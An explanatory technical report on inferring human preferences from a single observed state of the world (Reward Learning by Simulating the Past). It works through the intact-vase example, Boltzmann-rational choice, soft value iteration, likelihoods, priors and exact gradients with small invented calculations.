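# Inferring what people want from one observed state of the world by simulating the past

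## What can a single state of the world reveal about what people want?

Reward learning from the state of the world is an artificial intelligence technique for inferring what a person wants from how they have left their surroundings. It belongs to reward learning, a field in which researchers try to infer people's goals from evidence so that designers need not write down every goal. The only evidence here is one snapshot of a place at the moment a robot starts work there. Researchers treat the snapshot as the end of human activity that nobody recorded and look for the goals that would best explain why the activity ended in that state and not another.

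The usual example, described in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), is a household robot whose owner, Alice, asks it to go to a purple door without mentioning the vase on the direct path. A robot rewarded only for being at the door will take that path and break the vase. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) points out that the robot can predict the breakage exactly, but its reward doesn't make a broken vase worse than a whole one. Yet the vase is still whole when the robot arrives, even though Alice has been walking around the room for some time.

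### The argument from the intact vase

If Alice had wanted the vase broken, she would have broken it long ago, since that takes only one careless step. If she had not cared either way, she would have taken the shortest route across the room on every errand and probably knocked the vase over sooner or later. If she had wanted it whole, she would have walked round it each time. We would expect to find the vase intact only if Alice was careful, so she probably cares about it, and the robot should walk round it too.

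An intact vase is weaker evidence against indifference than against Alice wanting it broken. If she had wanted it broken, she would almost certainly have broken it, whereas an indifferent Alice would break it only by accident. Suppose, for illustration, that an indifferent Alice has a 20% chance of knocking the vase over each time she crosses the room. After one crossing, the vase has an 80% chance of surviving, which hardly distinguishes her from a careful Alice, whose vase always survives. After ten crossings, its chance of surviving is about 11% (0.8^10 ≈ 0.107), so an intact vase is roughly nine times as probable if she was careful as if she was indifferent. The strength of the inference therefore depends on how long Alice was there and where she went.

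Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) give a shorter form of the argument without this step in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*. They write that a user who wanted the vase broken would already have broken it, so she probably wants it intact. This gives a reason to expect that breaking the vase would be bad, but it does not show how much Alice would mind, and so how long a detour is worth taking to avoid breaking it.

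### Effort and dust

The vase is one case of a more general rule that Shah and Krasheninnikov state in terms of effort. Keeping a vase whole in a busy room takes care. Alice would not have taken that care under most of the goals she might have had, so an intact vase rules out most of those goals. Dust settles on the vase without any effort from Alice, whatever she wants, so it gives the robot almost no reason to think that she values dust.

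Apples in a basket beside an apple tree are evidence of effort, since apples don't get into baskets on their own. From them the robot can infer a job it might take over, harvesting, whereas from the vase it could only infer something to avoid. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a similar household example of shoes lined up at the entrance, which somebody must have arranged. Carpets are more like dust. If walking on a carpet leaves no mark, the room looks the same whether Alice liked carpets, disliked them or never thought about them, so the final state can hardly show which is true.

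What a condition reveals about people's preferences depends on how it came about and has little to do with the kind of object. A dusty vase is nearly uninformative, but a clean floor in a room that people use every day is strong evidence that they want it clean. As Shah and Krasheninnikov observe, people who did not mind dirty floors would at some point have walked in with dirty shoes. To tell these cases apart, the robot has to know what happens in a room when nobody intervenes. Lindner and colleagues describe this as distinguishing what the user could not control from what she deliberately designed.

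The rule fails for some rooms. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. The mess shows that Bob put his effort elsewhere, but not how clean he would like the room to be if cleaning took no effort, which is what a cleaning robot would need to know.

People reason from traces in much the same way. *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, by Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, proposes that observers infer the mental states of someone they never saw by reconstructing that person's behaviour from physical evidence, and presents a computational model of the process. *What happened here?* examines what children infer from a conspicuous lack of evidence, a situation close to that of the unbroken vase, and finds that they readily reconstruct someone's actions from indirect evidence. The human observers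 in both studies already know a good deal about mud, mugs and vases, whereas a robot has to acquire that knowledge.

### Why designers forget the vase

The vase was an example in AI safety before anyone used it to infer preferences. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that must move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because a reward that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly treats every other aspect as worthless. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and listing everything it could harm may not be feasible.

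Researchers call such unintended damage a negative side effect. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) includes a real case from Florida, where a robot vacuum cleaner ran over animal faeces and continued its cleaning cycle, smearing the mess around the house. Shah and Krasheninnikov ask readers to find the flaws in a reward that gives a robot waiter one point per dish served, with an incentive to be quick. Their list, which they call incomplete, includes tracking dirt onto the furniture, knocking over a cabinet of wine bottles, getting in the way during a power cut, and splitting dishes into smaller ones to serve more of them.

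Designers leave these things out because nobody thinks to ask for a clean floor or upright bottles when the floor is already clean and the bottles are already upright. Shah and colleagues build their proposal on this observation. The preferences that people forget to mention tend to be the ones their surroundings already satisfy, so those surroundings are a good place to look for them.

Amodei and colleagues had a similar idea earlier. They expected side effects to be harmful on average because side effects disturb a status quo that may reflect human preferences. One remedy they discussed was to penalise the robot for changing the environment. As they note, a simple penalty of this kind makes the robot resist every source of change, including natural processes and other people's actions. Better versions compare the world with what would have happened had the robot done nothing, but they still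 penalise changes that people want. In Shah and Krasheninnikov's example, a robot that has to fetch coffee might buy a cup to avoid having an "impact" on the water and the coffee maker. If the robot can work out what Alice cares about, it can in principle leave the vase alone and still use the coffee maker.

### States, actions and rewards

To turn the argument into a calculation, researchers use the Markov decision process, the standard model of acting step by step. A *state* $s$ is a complete description of the world at one moment. In the room, it would give the position of the person or robot and the condition of the vase. At each step, the person or robot takes an *action* $a$, such as moving one square to the left. The *dynamics* give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on anything earlier. A *policy*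 is a rule for choosing actions, which may involve chance. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions.

The *reward* is a number attached to each state, and the person or robot tries to collect as much of it as possible over a fixed number of steps. Shah and colleagues take it to be a weighted sum of *features*, which are measured properties of the state:

$$r(s) = \theta^{\top} f(s)$$

Here $f(s)$ is the list of feature values in state $s$, and $\theta$ is the list of weights, one per feature. In the room with the vase, the features are the number of broken vases, whether the agent is standing on a carpet, and whether the agent is at each door. Learning what Alice wants then means learning the weights $\theta$.

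A small example, again with invented figures, shows how a single missing weight produces the accident. The robot has ten steps. The direct path through the vase brings it to the purple door at step 5, and the detour brings it there at step 7. With a weight of 1 on being at the purple door and 0 on everything else, the direct path scores 6 (one point for each of steps 5 to 10) and the detour scores 4, so the robot breaks the vase. Suppose the robot has the same knowledge of the room but also a weight of −1 on broken vases. If the vase breaks at step 3, the direct path loses a point for each of steps 3 to 10 and scores −2, so the robot takes the detour.

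Alice starts in state $s_{-T}$ and acts for $T$ steps, ending in state $s_0$. The robot starts from $s_0$ and observes nothing that happened before it.

### From behaviour to reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for a policy that collects a lot of it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) tries to recover a reward function from expert demonstrations, which are recorded trajectories of somebody doing a task well (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell set out the problem in 2000 because they wanted models of how humans and animals learn, and rewards that could drive an artificial agent. They also argued that a reward is often a more concise description of behaviour than a list of what to do in each situation.

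In IRL, several different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal, so demonstrations alone do not identify the reward, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* also explains. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal. Practitioners therefore prefer rewards that make the observed behaviour *probable*, usually assuming that the demonstrator sometimes errs but chooses good actions more often than bad ones.

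Shah and colleagues call their problem IRL from a single state. It uses the framework of IRL with almost none of the data, since a demonstration gives every state and every action, while the robot in Alice's room has only the last state. The ambiguity of ordinary IRL is therefore worse here. A short list of sensible features and knowledge of the dynamics limit this ambiguity. Without knowing the dynamics, the robot could not tell the dust from the apples.

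Shah and Krasheninnikov explain the principle with a procedure they call "completely intractable". For each possible reward function, the procedure simulates what Alice would have done if she had that reward, and keeps the reward if she ends up in states compatible with the one the robot sees. This immediately rules out rewards that favour broken vases, and mostly rules out indifferent ones. Their actual method replaces the yes-or-no check with the probability that Alice, if she had a given reward, would have left the room exactly as it is.

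Jeon and colleagues later grouped this kind of evidence with the others that robots can learn from. They treat each as a choice that a person makes, roughly rationally, from a set of options. Someone who compares two robot motions chooses between them, and someone who switches a robot off chooses that over letting it continue. When the evidence is the state of the world, the options are all the states that Alice could have left behind. She did not intend her choice as a message to the robot, and Jeon and colleagues describe such information as something that people "leak". They also warn, and this applies with some force to the vase, that when the options are implicit the robot has to guess them, and a wrong guess can lead to a worse reward.

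### What the authors claimed

Rohin Shah, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Jordan Alexander, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan wrote the 2019 paper at the University of California, Berkeley, and presented it as a poster at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They claimed to have identified the state in which a robot starts work as a source of information about human preferences, and to have derived an algorithm that extracts this information, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). They tested the algorithm on a handful of gridworlds, simulated rooms made of squares and small enough for a computer to list every state. In one, the robot reached a purple door without breaking a vase, although nobody had given it a penalty for breaking vases.

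The paper calls two of its assumptions unrealistic: that the robot knows the dynamics, and that a person has written out the features by hand. It says that learning from one state alone is not possible without them, but expresses optimism that later work could relax both.

Shah, then a graduate student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), published two posts about the paper (CHAI, *Rohin Shah Publishes Blog Posts on Learning Preferences*, 2019). Speaking for himself and not his co-authors, he wrote that his main aim was to show how much one can learn about preferences from the state of the world, and that he was not attached to doing so by simulating the past. He did not mean the inferred reward to serve as a utility function, a score for a powerful system to maximise without limit. One reason he gave was that a system without a good model of human error cannot do better than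 the humans it learned from, so it should mostly leave things as they are. He hoped, more modestly, to prevent some bad outcomes and to learn what people do *not* want done, which is hard to get feedback on, without requiring more from the people who supervise the system.

Shah acknowledged that he could not explain how the idea would lead to a solution to AI safety as a whole. He also did not offer it as a replacement for penalties on impact, which many researchers hope will prevent catastrophes. When a reader asked how it compared with recording many people over months or years and running ordinary IRL on the recordings, Shah guessed that the recordings would work better because they contain far more data.

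## How probable is the observed state under a given reward?

The robot compares rewards by their *state likelihood*, $p(s_0 \mid \theta)$, the probability of the observed state if Alice had a given reward. Calculating it requires a model of how Alice chooses actions and a way to sum over everything she might have done.

### How Alice chooses

Suppose the model assumed that Alice always takes the best available action. One slip would then wreck the inference. If she treasures her glasses but once dropped one, the broken glass would have probability zero under every reward that penalises breakage, and the robot would have to conclude that she doesn't mind. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that she is *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that better actions are likelier but every action has some chance:

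$$\pi_t(a \mid s, \theta) = \exp\big(Q_t(s,a;\theta) - V_t(s;\theta)\big)$$

Here $Q_t(s,a;\theta)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$, roughly the reward Alice can expect from then on if she takes that action and keeps choosing in the same noisy way. The term $V_t(s;\theta) = \ln \sum_a \exp Q_t(s,a;\theta)$ makes the probabilities of all her actions add up to one.

How often Alice picks each action depends only on the differences between the actions' values. If she has two actions with the same value, she picks each half the time. If one is better by 1, she picks it 73% of the time, and if it is better by 5, more than 99% of the time.

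Some versions of the model include a *temperature*, a separate setting for how noisy the choices are. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023), which is about guessing where somebody is heading from a snapshot taken on the way, uses one. Shah and colleagues do not. In their model, the size of the weights also sets the noise, since doubling every weight has the same effect on behaviour as making Alice twice as sensitive to differences in value. A weight of −1 on broken vases is therefore relative to Alice's noise, and the robot cannot tell a mild preference that she pursues reliably from a strong one that she pursues unreliably.

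Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) derived the exponential formula in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. They showed that it describes the policy that reproduces the average features of some observed behaviour and is otherwise as random as possible. They measured randomness by *causal entropy*, which counts the uncertainty in each action given only what the agent knew when taking it. They also proved that, among all policies that use the same information, this one has the smallest worst-case error, measured by the logarithm of the probability it gives to what people actually do.

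*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes the same agent as maximising its reward plus a bonus for randomising. The bonus lets the model treat poor actions as random mistakes, so no feasible behaviour has probability zero. This suits a person who occasionally bumps into things better than one who always misjudges the width of the same doorway, because in this model a mistake becomes rarer only if it loses more reward.

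### Working backwards from the end

The value of an action depends on what happens afterwards, so the calculation starts at the end and works back. Alice's states run from $s_{-T}$ to $s_0$. Shah and colleagues also give her one last action in $s_0$, which has no effect on anything the robot sees, and set the value of everything after it to zero: $V_1(s) = 0$ for every state. Then, for $t = 0, -1, -2$ and so on back to $-T$,

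$$Q_t(s,a) = \theta^{\top} f(s) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s')$$

$$V_t(s) = \ln \sum_a \exp Q_t(s,a)$$

where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ stands for the dynamics. The first line adds the reward of the current state to the average value of the next one. The second line combines the values of all the actions available in a state into a single value for that state.

This procedure is *soft value iteration*. Ziebart and colleagues note that replacing the logarithm of the sum in the second line with the maximum, the value of the best action, turns it into ordinary value iteration, the standard way to find an optimal policy. The soft version always gives a value a little above the maximum. With two actions worth 0 and −5, it gives about 0.007, since the worse action adds little. It gives $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ when both are worth 0, a bonus for having two equally good options.

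The averaging in the first line matters when actions have uncertain results. Gleave and Toyer warn that the agent becomes risk-seeking if each whole path is instead scored by the exponential of its total reward, multiplied by the probability of the chance events along it. Suppose, with invented figures, that Alice can have a reward of 0 for certain or take a gamble that gives +10 one time in ten and −10 otherwise. The gamble averages −8, so under soft value iteration she takes it about three times in 10,000. Under whole-path scoring, the winning path scores $0.1 \times e^{10} \approx 2{,}203$ against 1 for the safe choice, so she takes the gamble more than 99.9% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) attributes this to the agent assuming it can influence the dynamics to some extent. A robot using such a model would mistake Alice's good luck for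 something she had arranged.

### Adding up the unseen past

With the policy in hand, the probability of a complete trajectory $\tau = (s_{-T}, a_{-T}, \dots, s_0, a_0)$ is a product:

$$p(\tau \mid \theta) = p(s_{-T}) \cdot \prod_{t=-T}^{0} \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t, \theta) \cdot \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The first factor is the probability of the starting state, which is 1 if the robot knows where Alice began. The first product multiplies the probabilities of her choices, and the second multiplies the probabilities of the states that followed them.

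The robot knows only $s_0$. The state likelihood is therefore the sum of this product over every possible value of everything else:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

Paths that the dynamics rule out contribute nothing. Alice's last action drops out as well, because its probabilities add up to one.

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data*, had already given a more general version of this sum, for cases where an observer sees only a summary of what a person did. In their example, Alice can walk to work by several routes with different scenery, and the observer tries to infer what she likes to look at from how long the walk took. Their likelihood adds up, over all plausible paths, the probability of the path times the probability that it would produce the observed summary. In the robot's problem, the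 summary is the last state. Shah and colleagues describe their method as an instance of this one. One difference is that Kangasrääsiö and Kaski assume optimal behaviour, whereas Shah and colleagues assume noisy choices.

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski name finding the set of plausible paths, and summing over it, as the main difficulty. If Alice has five actions (four directions and standing still) and takes 20 steps, she has about 95 trillion possible sequences of actions. In a small world there is a way round this, because two pasts that meet in the same state have the same prospects from there on. The robot can keep one running probability per state, $p_t(s)$ for Alice being in state $s$ at time $t$, and move it forward a step at a time:

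$$p_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s} p_t(s) \sum_{a} \pi_t(a \mid s, \theta)\, P(s' \mid s, a)$$

For a room with 100 states and deterministic actions, the recursion takes about 10,000 multiplications and gives the same total as adding up the probabilities of all 95 trillion paths. A similar recursion gives the gradient, the direction in which to change $\theta$ to make the observed state more probable.

### A vase that stays broken

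A small example, invented for this report, shows the calculation. Alice starts with a whole vase, and once it is broken it stays broken. At each step she acts either carefully, which leaves the vase as it is, or carelessly, which breaks it. The only feature is whether the vase is broken, so a state with a whole vase earns 0 and a state with a broken one earns $\theta$. If $\theta = -1$ she minds breakage, if $\theta = 0$ she is indifferent, and if $\theta = +1$ she likes it.

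For $\theta = -1$, the calculation starts at $t = 0$, where the value of either action is just the reward of the current state. This gives $V_0(\text{whole}) = \ln(e^0 + e^0) = 0.69$ and $V_0(\text{broken}) = \ln(e^{-1} + e^{-1}) = -0.31$. One step earlier, with the vase whole, acting carefully leads to a value of 0.69 and acting carelessly to −0.31. The difference is exactly 1, so Alice is careful with probability $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.73$. The value of having a whole vase at $t=-1$ is $\ln(e^{0.69} + e^{-0.31}) = 1.01$, and the value of a broken one is $-1 + \ln 2 - 0.31 = -0.61$. These two values are used to compute Alice's choice probabilities at $t=-2$, and the calculation continues backward in the same way.

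| Alice's choice at time | Value of being careful | Value of being careless | Probability of being careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.69 | −0.31 | 0.73 |
| −2 | 1.01 | −0.61 | 0.83 |
| −3 | 1.19 | −0.92 | 0.89 |

The vase survives three steps only if she is careful at each one, so the probability of finding it whole is $0.89 \times 0.83 \times 0.73 = 0.54$. She becomes less careful over time because a vase broken later earns −1 for fewer steps before the robot arrives, when the model stops counting rewards. The model therefore treats her as if she knew when the robot would arrive.

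Gleave and Toyer prove a result that gives a quick check. When actions have certain results and the starting state is known, each path has a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Over three steps there are eight sequences of careful and careless actions. One keeps the vase whole, with total reward 0. One breaks it at the last step and earns $\theta$. Two break it at the second step and earn $2\theta$, and four break it at the first step and earn $3\theta$. Hence

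$$p(\text{whole after 3 steps} \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\theta} + 2e^{2\theta} + 4e^{3\theta}}$$

which is 0.54 for $\theta=-1$, as before. For one step the same reasoning gives $1/(1+e^{\theta})$.

To turn these likelihoods into beliefs, the robot uses Bayes' rule: it multiplies each likelihood by the probability it gave to that reward beforehand (the *prior*) and rescales the results so that they add up to one (the *posterior*). With equal priors on the three rewards:

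| Weight on broken vases | Whole after one step | Posterior | Whole after three steps | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta = -1$ | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| $\theta = 0$ | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.125 | 0.18 |
| $\theta = +1$ | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.010 | 0.015 |

Between one step and three, the robot's confidence that she minds rises from about one half to four fifths.

An indifferent Alice breaks the vase half the time here because she picks between two actions at random. The robot's designer doesn't set this accident rate directly; it follows from the list of actions and the dynamics. If there were four careless actions and one careful one, an indifferent Alice would leave the vase whole after one step only 20% of the time, an Alice with $\theta=-1$ would do so 40% of the time, and the posterior for $\theta=-1$ would rise from 0.49 to 0.59. Rewards in this model depend only on states, so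 careful actions carry no penalty in themselves. Keeping the vase whole counts as effort because few of Alice's available actions would do so.

If carelessness instead breaks the vase only one time in five, an intact vase after one step has two possible pasts. Either Alice was careful, or she was careless and the vase survived. The likelihood is $0.55 + 0.45 \times 0.8 = 0.91$ for $\theta=-1$, 0.90 for $\theta=0$ and 0.89 for $\theta=+1$. The posterior for $\theta=-1$ is 0.337, barely above the prior of 0.333.

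Jeon and colleagues propose a variant that skips some of this arithmetic. For each state, they average all the trajectories that end in it, put the reward of that average into a single exponential, and divide by the sum of these exponentials over all the states Alice could have left. They call the result almost the same as the original, but the two differ in the vase example. If Alice is indifferent, every reward is zero, so the variant makes a whole vase and a broken one equally probable after any number of steps. The original sums over separate paths, so after three steps it gives a whole vase a probability of one in eight, because seven of the eight paths break it. The variant ignores how many paths lead to each state, and so loses much of the evidence against indifference.

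### What a recording would add

In ordinary IRL, the likelihood is the product over one known path with no sum around it. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski point out the convenience of this: the likelihood splits into separate factors, one for each step. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the factors for the dynamics become constants that don't depend on $\theta$. To find the best reward, one has only to maximise

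$$\sum_i \sum_t \ln \pi_t(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t}, \theta)$$

over the demonstrations $i$ and the time steps $t$. The dynamics still matter for working out the values inside the policy, but nobody has to ask how probable the recorded events were.

With one observed state, the logarithm sits outside the sum over pasts, so the dynamics no longer separate from the other factors and affect how much each imagined past counts. In the sturdy-vase example, if the robot had watched Alice be careless, the 0.8 probability that the vase survives carelessness would cancel, because it would be the same under every reward. But the robot did not watch, so the 0.8 affects how much of the probability of the unbroken vase comes from pasts in which Alice was careless and lucky. An error in that number would distort the inferred reward.

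How much information a snapshot loses compared with a recording depends on the snapshot. In the original example, carelessness always breaks the vase, so a vase that is still whole after three steps can only be the result of three careful actions. The snapshot therefore has the same likelihood as a recording of those actions, 0.54, and the robot can learn just as much from it.

A vase found broken after three steps has seven possible pasts. The likelihood of that state is 0.46 for $\theta=-1$, 0.875 for $\theta=0$ and 0.99 for $\theta=+1$, so the posterior for $\theta=-1$ falls to 0.20. If a recording shows that Alice was careful twice and broke the vase on the last step, the likelihoods are 0.20, 0.125 and 0.03, and the posterior for $\theta=-1$ is 0.57. A robot with the recording therefore concludes that Alice probably minds and had an accident, while a robot with only the snapshot thinks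 it more likely that she wanted the vase broken or didn't care.

### Dust

Suppose one unit of dust settles on the vase at every step, whatever Alice does, and the reward includes a second weight, $\theta_{\text{dust}}$, for each unit of dust. The vase carries 1, 2, 3 and then 4 units over the four states, including the starting state. If $\theta_{\text{dust}}=5$, each of the eight paths gains $5 \times (1+2+3+4) = 50$ in total reward. In the backward recursion, the values of the careful and careless actions rise by the same amount at each time, as does $V_t$. The policy depends only on the difference between the two action values, so it doesn't change. The probability of finding a whole, dusty vase is still 0.54 for $\theta=-1$, whatever the value of $\theta_{\text{dust}}$.

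The likelihood is therefore flat in $\theta_{\text{dust}}$, so the observed state doesn't change the robot's belief about dust. The same is true of any feature that appears in equal amounts in all the possible pasts, so the robot doesn't need a rule for ignoring dust.

Suppose instead that Alice could have wiped the vase just before the robot came. The probability that the vase is dusty after that single choice is $e^{\theta_{\text{dust}}}/(1+e^{\theta_{\text{dust}}})$, which is 0.27 if her weight on dust is −1 and 0.73 if it is +1. The dust therefore now suggests that she doesn't mind it.

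### How much does Alice mind?

So far the robot has chosen among three weights that somebody listed for it. Shah and colleagues let the weights take any value and first define the answer as the *maximum-likelihood* estimate, the $\theta$ that makes the observed state most probable:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\, \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta)$$

In the vase example, no weight maximizes the likelihood. After one step the likelihood of a whole vase is $1/(1+e^{\theta})$, which is 0.73 at $\theta=-1$, 0.993 at $\theta=-5$ and 0.99995 at $\theta=-10$. It keeps rising towards 1 as $\theta$ falls but never reaches it, so the estimate goes to minus infinity. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the formula for three steps behaves the same way. The problem didn't show earlier because the list had only three weights. If $\theta=-10$ were added, with equal priors on all four, the posterior after three steps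 would be 0.60 for −10 and 0.32 for −1.

Recordings have the same weakness. A recording of three careful actions has the same likelihood as the unbroken vase, so it also drives the weight to minus infinity. Ziebart and colleagues avoid this in their theorem by assuming that every action has a nonzero probability in the observed behaviour. They add that with little data, one can let the model miss the observed averages by a small margin, or penalise large weights.

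Shah and colleagues penalise large weights by placing a Gaussian (bell-shaped) prior on them. The robot then looks for the *maximum a posteriori* estimate, the $\theta$ with the highest posterior probability. For a prior with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, this means maximising

$$\ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) - \frac{\theta^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

For one step with unit variance, the slope of this expression is $-\dfrac{e^{\theta}}{1+e^{\theta}} - \theta$, which is zero at $\theta \approx -0.40$. At that point, the likelihood, which favors ever stronger dislike, balances the prior, which favors values near 0. After three steps the estimate is about −0.92, because longer survival is stronger evidence of dislike. For dust, the likelihood is the same for every $\theta$, so the estimate is exactly 0, as it would be if the robot had good evidence that Alice was indifferent. Unlike this single estimate,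 the full posterior could distinguish the two cases, and Shah and colleagues also give a method for sampling from it.

The prior keeps the estimate from diverging, but it also affects how much Alice seems to mind a broken vase. From the same observation of an intact vase, the one-step estimate is −1.04 with a prior variance of 4 and −0.12 with a variance of 0.25.

The choice of prior can change what the robot does. In the ten-step room, the direct path to the purple door earns 6 points but leaves the vase broken for eight steps, while the detour earns 4. If the robot simply adds the inferred weight to its instructions, the unit-variance prior's weight of −0.40 reduces the direct path to 2.8 points, so the robot takes the detour. The narrow prior's weight of −0.12 leaves the direct path with about 5.1 points, so the robot breaks the vase. After three steps, even the narrow prior gives a weight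 of −0.40, and the robot takes the detour.

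## How is the best-fitting reward found exactly in a small world?

In the vase example, a short formula gives the likelihood for every weight, and its slope shows where the best weight lies. Most rooms have no such formula, and the robot has to find several weights at once. Shah and colleagues therefore use *gradient ascent*, a standard method for finding a high point of a function. The robot starts with a guess for $\theta$ and computes the gradient of the log-likelihood, which is a list of slopes, one per weight. It moves each weight a short way in the direction of its slope and repeats until the slopes are close to zero. The gradient is hard to compute because the likelihood is a sum over trillions of possible pasts.

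### An average over possible pasts

The slope of a logarithm is the slope of the quantity inside it divided by that quantity. The gradient of $\ln p(s_0 \mid \theta)$ is therefore the sum of the gradients of all the path probabilities, divided by $p(s_0 \mid \theta)$. The same rule, read backwards, says that the gradient of each path probability is $p(\tau \mid \theta)\,\nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta)$. Putting the two together gives

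$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid s_0, \theta)\; \nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

because $p(\tau \mid \theta)/p(s_0 \mid \theta)$ is the probability of that past given the observed state.

The last factor is the gradient that ordinary IRL would use if somebody had recorded Alice following the path $\tau$. So the robot works out how a recording of each possible past would change the weights, then averages these changes, counting more probable pasts more heavily.

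The probability of each past depends on the current guess for $\theta$. Suppose the robot finds the vase broken after three steps, which leaves seven possible pasts. At $\theta = 0$ they are equally probable, and the vase is broken in 2.43 of Alice's states on average. At $\theta = -1$, the past in which she breaks it at the last step has a probability of 0.44, up from 0.14, and the average falls to 1.80. If the robot thinks Alice minds the vase being broken, it also thinks she probably broke it recently. It therefore has to recompute the average each time it changes $\theta$.

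### The gradient for one past

The probability of a path is the product of the starting state's probability, the probabilities of Alice's choices and the transition probabilities. Only the probabilities of her choices depend on $\theta$. The logarithm of the probability of a choice is $Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)$, so the robot needs the slopes of $Q$ and $V$ with respect to $\theta$.

Shah and colleagues show that the slope of $V_t(s)$ is the *expected feature count* $\mathcal{F}_t(s)$. This is the total of each feature that Alice would accumulate on average, from state $s$ at time $t$ until the end, if she acted on the current weights. The slope of the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is an average of the slopes of the exponents, and here the averaging weights are Alice's action probabilities. The slope of each $Q_t(s,a)$ is $f(s)$ plus the average slope of the next $V$. This gives a recursion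 that runs backwards from $\mathcal{F}_0(s) = f(s)$:

$$\mathcal{F}_t(s) = f(s) + \sum_a \pi_t(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \mathcal{F}_{t+1}(s')$$

The slope of the log-probability of a single choice follows by subtraction:

$$g_t(s,a) = f(s) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \mathcal{F}_{t+1}(s') - \mathcal{F}_t(s)$$

The first two terms are the expected feature counts after Alice chooses $a$, and the last is the expected counts before she chooses. The difference measures how unusual her choice was in terms of features. When she picks an action that leads to fewer broken vases than her average action would, $g$ is negative for the broken-vase feature, so lowering that feature's weight would make her choice more probable.

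The gradient for the whole path is the sum of these differences:

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta) = \sum_{t=-T}^{-1} g_t(s_t, a_t)$$

Alice's final action in $s_0$ contributes nothing, since nothing follows it and $\mathcal{F}_0(s_0)$ is just $f(s_0)$.

If the vase is whole after one step, Alice must have been careful. At $\theta = 0$ she is careless half the time, so the expected count of broken states before she chooses is 1/2. After she chooses to be careful, the count is 0, so the gradient is $0 - 1/2 = -0.5$.

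### When chance plays a part

In ordinary IRL there is a simpler formula. Ziebart and colleagues give the gradient as the average feature counts in the demonstrations minus the counts that the model expects. Shah and colleagues found this approximation insufficient for a single state and derived the exact form above. Rearranging it shows what the usual formula leaves out:

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta) = \sum_{t=-T}^{0} f(s_t) - \mathcal{F}_{-T}(s_{-T}) + \sum_{t=-T}^{-1}\Big(\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s_t,a_t)\,\mathcal{F}_{t+1}(s') - \mathcal{F}_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\Big)$$

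The first two terms, as usual, give what happened minus what the model predicts from the same starting state. The third corrects for luck by comparing, after each action, the average of everything that could have come next with what did. In a deterministic world only one thing could have come next, so the correction is zero. In a world with chance, it shrinks toward zero as the number of recordings grows, because each action's outcomes then occur in roughly their true proportions.

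The correction can matter when there is only a single past. Suppose dust settles on a clean table with probability 1/2, whatever Alice does, and the robot finds the table dusty after one step. The usual formula gives $1 - 0.5 = +0.5$, so the robot would raise the weight on dust and conclude that she likes it. The correction adds $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$, which brings the gradient to zero. As Shah and colleagues explain, Alice did not know which state would follow when she chose her action, so she should get no credit for the outcome.

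Lindner and colleagues drop the correction in their version for large worlds because it is expensive to compute and zero in expectation. It is zero on average over everything that might follow Alice's actions. The robot, however, averages only over pasts that end in the observed state, and lucky outcomes are more common among those. The sturdy vase, which breaks only one time in five when Alice is careless, shows the difference. After one step at $\theta = 0$, the expected count of broken states is 0.1. If the vase is whole, there are two possible pasts:

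- Alice was careful, with probability 5/9 given the whole vase, and $g = 0 - 0.1 = -0.1$.
- Alice was careless and lucky, with probability 4/9, and $g = 0.2 - 0.1 = +0.1$.

The average is about $-0.011$. Without the correction, both pasts would give $-0.1$, so the robot would treat an almost uninformative vase as evidence nine times as strong as it is. With a unit-variance prior, the final estimate would be about $-0.10$ instead of $-0.01$. Leaving out the correction does no harm in a deterministic simulator, but it could mislead a robot in an environment where much happens by chance.

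*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a similar weakness in earlier algorithms for a related model, which assigns probabilities to whole paths. When outcomes depended on chance, those algorithms computed only approximate gradients, and the rewards they learned were worse in experiments. The paper's solution is also a dynamic programme that computes the gradient exactly.

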